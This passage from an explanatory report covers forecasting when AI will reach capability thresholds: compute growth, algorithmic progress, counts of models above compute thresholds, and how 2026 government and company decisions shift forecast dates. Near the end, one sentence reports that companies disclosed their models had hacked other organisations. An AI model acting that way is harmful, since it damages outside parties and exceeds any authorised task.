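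More recent measures show growth continuing at different speeds. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its latest findings, and the last comes from its data on chip sales.

| Measure | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3× (doubles every seven months) |
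| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× |

Spending understates growth in compute because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. OpenAI's threefold rise in spending therefore buys nearly four times as much computing. Worldwide chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at about 6× a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant.

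### What could slow it down

The leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply, which can continue only until they use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining 4× a year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

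Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a data centre costing $10 billion or more takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. The central estimate in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion must wait longer each time. These longer waits would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The slowdown isn't visible in spending yet. OpenAI's spending was growing 2.2× a year when Epoch AI wrote the piece, and that growth has since sped up to 3× a year.

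Training time also limits growth in compute. The compute in a run equals the number of chips times their speed times how long they run, and Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If the number and speed of chips kept growing as before, compute growth would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

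Limits on chips and data are further off or less certain. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach the central estimate in early 2030. Text could run short earlier. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the web archive Common Crawl holds about 240 trillion. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times.

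Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to it, most of it partly guaranteed by Google or the chip designer Broadcom. But the companies that own the largest data centres were on course to spend more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They increasingly depend on lenders being willing to keep financing them.

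Training models and serving customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10× a year and supply 3–4×. A company that needs chips to meet this demand may train smaller models than its total compute would allow.

Together, these limits make a fixed growth rate of 5× a year a poor assumption for forecasts that run past about 2028. A hundredfold increase in compute takes 2.9 years at 5× a year, but 5 years at 2.5× a year.

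### What more compute buys

AI progress has at least four sources: larger training runs on text, better algorithms, reinforcement learning after the main run, and more compute each time a model answers. Training compute normally includes reinforcement learning but never the compute used to answer, so capability can rise a lot while training compute hardly changes.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an example. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but won't estimate its training compute from its test scores because o1 uses so much extra compute to answer questions. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28, a gap equal to nearly a year of normal frontier progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 scores only 2.09.

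Grok 4, by contrast, had the largest known training run but scores 2.51, the same as OpenAI's earlier o3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers think xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had found by spending compute on experiments.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. A widely cited estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that estimate by removing innovations from a small modern language model one at a time. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, well below the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with estimates for innovations left out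 of the experiments, the total gain was less than 100-fold at small scales.

Most of the missing gain came from two changes that help larger models more. The more important one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that current language models use. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance. They extrapolated this to a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. The other change, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain in their reconstruction.

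The extrapolation is very long, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. They also had to assume which data rule developers followed, and the reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Still, it gives a specific reason to doubt that algorithms improve at a rate independent of model size. If an old invention becomes more valuable as models grow, measured efficiency rises every year even without new inventions.

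This makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of time. Let C be training compute and t the date, and suppose

capability = a + b × ln C + g × t,

where b is the effect of compute and g is progress that would happen anyway. If compute has grown steadily, then ln C = c + r × t, and substituting gives

capability = (a + b × c) + (b × r + g) × t.

The data determine only the sum b × r + g. A large effect of compute (b) with little independent progress (g) fits the data as well as a small effect with a lot of independent progress, and both give the same forecast until the growth rate of compute (r) changes.

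Suppose compute growth had slowed from 5× to 2.2× a year when GPT-5 came out, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-5 was 1.09 units short of a month-long horizon, and the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year.

| What drove past progress | Units per year after the slowdown | Years to a month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discoveries only | 0.55 | 2.0 |
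| Half compute, half independent discoveries | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| Compute only, including gains that depend on scale | 0.28 | 4.0 |

The *Rosetta Stone* paper's central estimates are close to the middle row. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the bottom row is more accurate, because comparing models from different years counts gains that depend on scale as gains from the passage of time.

### A forecast in which progress follows compute

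Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the bottom row and work out what follows. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at λ ÷ β times the same rate. If experiments and training each take a constant share of research compute, then

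growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A forecaster doesn't need to know λ, β or γ separately, because past data give the ratio of the two growth rates.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained slightly less than a straight line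 would predict. The comparison supports a constant γ but doesn't test the claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% success, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years.

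Delays are longer for harder thresholds because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate of the compute behind the accounting firm's bookkeeping trend halves in July 2027. The horizon has doubled twice by then, and the two doublings still needed to reach 64 hours take a year each instead of six months, so it reaches 64 hours in July 2029, one year late. Reaching 1,024 hours takes eight doublings in total, six of them after the slowdown, so it would happen three years late.

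The model assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they let research labour contribute too. In that version, if human or AI labour keeps growing while compute growth slows, growth in the horizon slows by less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) questions whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI that improves its own algorithms. METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration also counts against strict proportionality, under which progress can't double in speed unless compute growth does.

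The delay for a one-month horizon also depends on the old seven-month doubling time. Most of the dates calculated earlier from Claude Opus 4.6 fall before the projected slowdown. The model is more useful for thresholds well beyond a month, where the forecaster can treat its delays as one scenario and an unchanged trend as another.

### When the threshold is an amount of compute

Trend regression works best when the threshold is itself a quantity of compute. Compute has natural units, the record covers hundreds of models, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how compute translates into capabilities. For example, if training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's level, the first run of 10^28 FLOP would come in about May 2027. If it grows 3× a year, that run would come in spring 2028.

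Regulators also need to know how many models will exceed a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this in April 2025 for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and several higher ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. They combined a detailed forecast of 3.4× a year with a historical rate of 6.3×, giving the first three times the weight, for a median of about 4.1×.
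2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.
3. Give the largest model between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and divide the total among size classes as in 2017–2023, when each class received about ten times as much as the class a tenth its size.
4. Fill each class with models until its compute runs out, count those above the threshold, and repeat 1,000 times with different random inputs.

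Kumar and Manning then ran the method on 2020 to 2023. All 12 actual counts, for three thresholds in four years, fell within the method's 90% intervals. For example, 19 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in 2023, against a predicted median of 22 and an interval from 13 to 44. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method correctly predicted zero for four of the 12 counts, and they had set its inputs using data from the same years.

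The table compares their forecasts with the models Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. Forecasts are medians with 90% intervals.

| Threshold | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Identified by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 33, plus 22 possible |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 3 with published estimates |

The forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was on course. Kumar and Manning's median rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. The known models above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, though the compute figure for Claude is speculative. Three models is at the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of 2025, with half a year still to go.

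This list ends with models from mid-2025, so it can't be used to properly score the forecasts for late 2025 or 2026. Eight of its 33 models have no numerical compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI inferred compute for some other models from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

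Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. The agreement is only modest support, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database. The count also depends on whether a further-trained version of a model counts separately, which matters more as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count two.

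Kumar and Manning expect 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with an interval from 103 to 306. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would instead capture 14 to 16 new models each year. To apply it, a regulator would need companies to disclose the size of their largest runs.

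## Government action and company decisions

Shortages of chips, power or money build up over years, so a forecaster can often see them coming in the data, but governments and companies can change the pace of AI suddenly. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both postponed large training runs. To account for such decisions, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each one is and how far it would move the crossing date, and there is little evidence for either estimate.

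### Why these decisions resist quantification

Forecasters have few precedents to work from, and these can mislead. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy (2026) writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructs security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for assessing unreleased models. The president had earlier refused to sign an almost identical draft. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* found only one major change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, and was surprised that the president had signed. A forecaster who relied on the earlier refusal would have given the order a low probability.

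Decision-makers also react to forecasts, so a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon can help to delay it. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that when employees of AI companies published a letter asking for ways to slow frontier AI development, Anthropic endorsed it and cited its own research on self-improving AI.

Companies and governments react to their rivals too. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Government decisions depend a lot on how far ahead of China American officials believe they are. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown. Nobody had a clear answer, so forecasters have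 no known lead at which to expect one.

Outsiders can't see many of these decisions, so a forecaster may not be able to tell whether an event in the tree has already happened. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies decide how much evaluators such as METR may see and publish.

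Even a publicly known decision has an uncertain effect on when AI reaches a threshold. A company that postpones a training run by six weeks might reach the threshold six weeks later, a few days later or no later at all, depending on which work it stopped and which it continued.

### Delaying a release and delaying a capability

When a company finishes a model but keeps it from customers, the release is delayed but the capability already exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about Anthropic's later delay, quotes the post.

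The date chosen for Mythos can put the measured speed of progress above or below Anthropic's threshold of double the baseline, even though the model's score is the same. Anterola and colleagues' ratio of 2.7 times the baseline counts the 134 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Counting to mid-June, when the hold ended, gives 203 days and a ratio of 1.8, while counting to mid-February gives 83 days and a ratio of 4.3. Only the April figure treats the models consistently, because Opus 4.5 must also have existed for some time before its release.

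Which date to forecast depends on who needs the forecast. The accounting firm wants to buy a bookkeeping model, so it should forecast the release date and account for anything that might delay it. A regulator worried about what developers can do with a model internally should forecast when the model will first exist.

If a fixed review period before release delays every model from some date onwards by L days, the trend line moves L days to the right and keeps its slope. A 30-day review would therefore delay every later crossing date by at most 30 days, less than a quarter of METR's 131-day doubling time. The delay doesn't grow, because the developer can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one.

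However, a release delay can slow progress in capabilities at other companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed each release by an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have roughly six fewer months of models to learn from. Someone forecasting Chinese models would have to treat the release delay as a delay in capability.

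### Government cases

Ten days after the president signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

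OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare considers the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government may not treat all companies alike. According to one view in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials acted against Anthropic more because of an almost year-long feud over military uses of Claude than out of fear of the model. If so, the case is weak evidence about the risk to other developers.

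Chip export controls affect capability more directly, because they limit the computing power that developers in the targeted country can buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. American companies have set most of the capability records since then, so the worldwide trend shows no obvious break from the controls. The controls may have slowed the progress of Chinese models, but a trend fitted to those models also reflects what their developers learned from American ones.

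A ban would be a much larger event. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An event-tree node worded as "Congress bans superintelligence" would not cover that narrower ban.

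### Company cases

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed its scaling. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold then. Rodriguez adds that outside testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its new model, Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

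The available data can't isolate the effect of this pause. The pause may have contributed to the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, but many other things may have too.

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches found the statement among the risk factors. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

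Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

The table compares the two methods on all of these cases. The middle column assumes a trend in record scores by release date.

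| Decision | What a fitted trend would have shown | What a tree node would have had to state |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two models | No change, because both models had already come out | The government uses export controls against a released model and lifts the order within weeks |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A later point only if the chart uses the date of general release | The government asks a developer to restrict its first customers, and the developer agrees |
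| Chip export controls | No clear break in the worldwide record | How many fewer chips a particular group of developers gets, and for how long |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | No change | Congress passes a ban, the president signs it and officials enforce it before the crossing date |
| Hold on Mythos | A high score arriving up to four months late | A developer finishes a record-setting model and withholds it for four months |
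| OpenAI's pause | Perhaps a gap before a later model, with no sign of its cause | Which training stops, for how long, and what research continues |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay and 14-day rule | Nothing yet, then perhaps a slightly late model | Pretraining starts six weeks late, smaller research continues, and new models wait 14 days before helping with capabilities research |

A forecaster in January 2026 could hardly have anticipated most of the entries in the last column. Broader nodes, such as "a government restricts a leading model", would have been easier to write, but each would have covered events with very different effects on when AI reaches the threshold.

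### How six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a policy's effect by modeling AI development with and without it and comparing the arrival dates of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back those capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

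The main reason for the low figure is that research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and train existing models further. When the large run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found in the meantime. A simplified version of the calculation is

delay = length of pause × share of progress that stops × share of the lost progress never made up.

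Suppose a fifth of progress depends on the postponed run and Anthropic later makes up all but 30% of what it lost. The delay is then 42 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.5 days. The 20% and 30% are invented, but their product must be between 5% and 7% to give Lifland's result.

Amodei expects a larger effect. In the notes to his essay, he acknowledges that smaller-scale research will offset some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks, a forecaster could reasonably use a range of two to nearly 42 days for the effect.

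Whether a company can catch up depends partly on how a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely return to where it would have been. A company can start a larger training run on the day a pause ends if it has kept buying chips, but not if it has cancelled its data centres.

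Other policies have much larger estimated effects for their length. In the table, a "superhuman AI researcher" can fully automate AI research, and "white-collar automation" means AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Policy | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to white-collar automation |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
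| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day rule adds more time than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. If each model helps to build the next, a wait before using one also delays its successors. By the time AI can automate most white-collar work, the estimated delay is about twice as long as a single wait. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, and that the longer wait covers even small improvements. Anthropic has promised its 14-day rule only as an experiment.

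Limiting compute has an even larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on research to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research before the cap.

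A quick calculation gives a similar answer. Falling from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If a company's compute quadruples each year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the cut sets its research compute back about 13 months. If capability follows compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the time horizon would eventually fall behind by about the same amount. The agreement may be partly luck, because their basic model leaves out AI that speeds up research without more compute.

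Estimates of the delay from a single policy run from a few days to a year, so a tree with one node for "companies slow down" would combine delays that differ by a factor of more than 100. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, separates the policies by when they take effect. A compute cap slows research immediately, while the effect of a deployment lag builds up over time, so a cap would delay a threshold only months away by much more.

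### Do trends already include ordinary decisions?

A forecaster who fits trends could object that most of these nodes are unnecessary, because companies have always postponed models, changed plans and dealt with new laws, and past measurements already include the effects. Extending the trend and then adding time for delays would count those delays twice. On this view, only an unprecedented act, such as a worldwide ban, needs a node.

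An earlier delay supports the objection. In November 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that Anthropic had postponed a major model, that OpenAI and Google were reportedly facing delays too, and that there had been no major leap in language models since GPT-4. METR's time horizons still grew faster from 2024 onwards than before, even though that period included the delays. A forecaster who had responded to the delays by adding several months to every crossing date would not have anticipated this faster growth.

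The 2026 decisions also had small effects compared with the noise in the data. This table converts the time each decision lasted into doublings, using METR's doubling time of 131 days and the pessimistic assumption that each decision delayed capability by as long as it lasted.

| Decision | Length | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.11 |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | 0.15 |
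| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 42 days | 0.32 |
| Hold on Mythos | about 120 days | 0.92 |

METR's usual error for a single model is about one doubling, so nobody could reliably detect any of these in its chart. The first three are well within that error. The hold on Mythos delayed a release, and it fell entirely within the period in which METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic.

But a delay that is invisible in past data can still matter if delays become more common. Rodriguez describes pausing the largest training run as something AI companies almost never do. A trend fitted to 2019–2025 therefore contains few such pauses, and it would give dates that are too early if companies now paused every few months. The correction is

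extra delay per year = (expected pauses per year − pauses per year in the data) × average delay from each.

Suppose the data contain one pause a year, each pause delays capability by a month, and the forecaster now expects three a year. Only the two additional pauses a year change the forecast, so a crossing date two years away becomes about four months later, not six.

The objection therefore holds for ordinary postponements and for policies that were in force throughout the measured period, as chip export controls were for METR's trend since 2023. It fails when delays become more frequent or when a policy is much larger than anything in the record. A ban or a 15% compute cap therefore needs its own node in the event tree, while Anthropic's six-week delay needs one only if the forecaster expects many more like it.

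### Estimating a policy node

A forecaster can estimate a node for such an event in four steps. The example again uses the accounting firm, whose trend in July 2026 gave a crossing date of July 2028.

1. **Define the event.** The definition should name who acts, what must stop, for how long and by when. The firm could use "a government orders the leading developers to stop training more capable models for at least six months, beginning before July 2028". Different policies need different definitions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research, which would slow training without stopping it.

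2. **Choose a reference class.** This is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes a rate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions three candidates. Biologists discussed how to limit risky DNA research at the Asilomar conference in 1975, the US government tried to build agreement on limiting cryptography in the 1990s, and competition with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. The cases point in different directions, and they are famous examples, not a sample. A usable class also has to count the years and technologies in which nobody imposed a limit.

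3. **Set a hazard rate.** If the event hasn't happened in n years, a common rule of thumb gives the chance of at least one in the next m years as m ÷ (n + m + 1). Suppose the firm finds no such order in the past four years. The chance over the next two is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. If it counts 16 years without one, back to the start of the deep-learning boom, the chance is 2 ÷ 19, or 11%. The corresponding rates for a single year are 17% and 6%.

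4. **Estimate the delay if the event happens.** The firm's tree has a deadline at the end of 2029, which is 17 months after the crossing date. An order that delays the threshold by a year therefore doesn't cause the firm to miss its deadline. If the firm gives a 30% chance that the delay would exceed 17 months, this event derails the forecast with a probability of 0.29 × 0.3 = 9% on the shorter history and 3% on the longer one.

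In this example, the choice of history changes the answer by a factor of almost three, and no data can settle which choice is right. The reference class also depends on how governments act. A count of laws passed by Congress would have missed both interventions of June 2026. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the administration's approach as broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules, and Axios calls it a "shadow AI policy" made case by case. When officials follow no fixed rule, forecasters have little basis for assuming a stable rate of intervention.

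A constant yearly rate is also doubtful because governments may respond to what AI does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have often made efforts on the scale needed once they had the will. They already had much to respond to in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents between July and September in which companies disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations.

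A forecaster who expects governments to respond to capability can set the chance of a major restriction per doubling instead of per year. If that chance is 10% per doubling, the chance of a restriction during the firm's four doublings is 34%, however fast they happen. With a 10% chance per year, the total would be 19% if the doublings took two years and 10% if they took one, although governments would have seen AI improve by the same amount.

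The delay in step 4 has a rough upper limit if the United States acts alone and wants to stay ahead. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates this lead is generally six to 12 months. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could slow down further without losing its lead, because Chinese developers depend partly on following American ones. Lifland argues that a slowdown of many years would probably require an international agreement. A forecaster who gives a high probability to delays longer than about a year should therefore have a reason to expect such an agreement or a government willing to lose its lead.

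### Probabilities from experts and markets

Because there are so few past cases, many forecasters will ask other people for a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that the 30% risk from regulation in their 2043 tree was a guess, and policy experts may not do much better. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes one policy prediction. Its author argued in early June that the voluntary testing order really created a licensing system, and by 26 June judged that events had confirmed this. The essay's account of the prediction includes no probability or date, so forecasters can't score it or turn it into a node.

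Published AI forecasts may also leave out policy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An overall probability must also include the branch with a slowdown. If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown had a 25% chance, the overall probability would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%.

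In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Markets can react to news within minutes, and traders who are wrong lose money. Contract wording is a serious weakness in markets on AI policy. A contract on whether Congress would require licences for AI models in 2026 could pay nothing even though, on Lawfare's reading, developers already faced licensing in practice.

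Prices for distant events can also misstate the probability even when traders agree on it. Suppose all traders think a ban within three years has a 10% chance, the market pays no interest, and savings elsewhere earn 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 if there is no ban is then worth 0.9 ÷ 1.04³ = 80 cents today. Nobody gains by paying more for it, so the contract on a ban can stay at 20 cents, double the 10% chance that traders give it.

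Conditional forecasts create a further problem for step 4. If experts or a market forecast the crossing date with and without a new law, the difference may not be the delay the law causes, because governments are more likely to regulate when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the fast one, AI would reach the threshold in 2028 without a law, and a law has a 60% chance of passing. In the slow one, AI would reach it in 2032 without a law, and a law has a 20% chance. In both, the law adds one year.

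Among futures with the law, three-quarters are fast, and the average date is 2030.0. Among those without it, a third are fast, and the average is 2030.7. The law therefore appears to bring the threshold forward by eight months, although it delays the threshold by a year in every future. Both averages are correct forecasts for someone who learns whether the law has passed. To estimate the delay, the forecaster should ask each expert to imagine one future in detail and then say how much later AI would reach the threshold in that same future if the law passed.

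## Combining event branches with fitted trends

A forecaster can combine the two methods by using an event tree for the few events that would change the trend, such as a ban or a sudden acceleration, and a regression to estimate the crossing date on each branch. Each branch is then a regime, a possible future in which one trend holds. The tree can leave out ordinary technical steps, because the measured trend already reflects how quickly researchers have been solving problems. The forecaster also doesn't have to assume that nothing will interrupt the current trend, since the tree includes events that would.

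If the regimes don't overlap and together cover every possibility, then

P(crossing by date t) = sum over all regimes of P(regime) × P(crossing by t | regime).

The accounting firm's trend reaches a 64-hour bookkeeping horizon in July 2028. Suppose the firm wants the probability of getting there by the end of 2028, and its forecaster chooses these (invented) numbers:

| Regime | Probability | Chance of crossing by end of 2028 | Product |
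|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.4400 |
| Trend accelerates | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.2425 |
| Trend slows through policy or compute limits | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7425 |

The answer is about 74%. The 0.80 comes from the fitted line and its interval. The forecaster repeats the calculation with a steeper slope for the second row, and with a model such as Whitfill and colleagues' for the third. In that model, slower growth in compute slows the growth of the time horizon.

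As with an ordinary tree, forecasters find the median date by repeating the sum for several deadlines. They can't average the regimes' crossing dates, because a regime with a permanent ban has no crossing date.

### How much an unknown weight can matter

Moving probability from one regime to another changes the total by

amount moved × difference between the two regimes' chances of crossing.

Nobody can say whether the chance of a slowdown is 20% or 35%, but the difference changes the forecast for this deadline by only seven or eight points. If the firm's forecaster moves 15 points from "continues" to "slows", the total falls by 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.075, from 74% to 67%. The firm needs even less precision if it only wants to know whether AI is more likely than not to reach the threshold in time. If the other two regimes kept the same relative probabilities, the chance of a slowdown would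 have to exceed 64% before the total fell below half.

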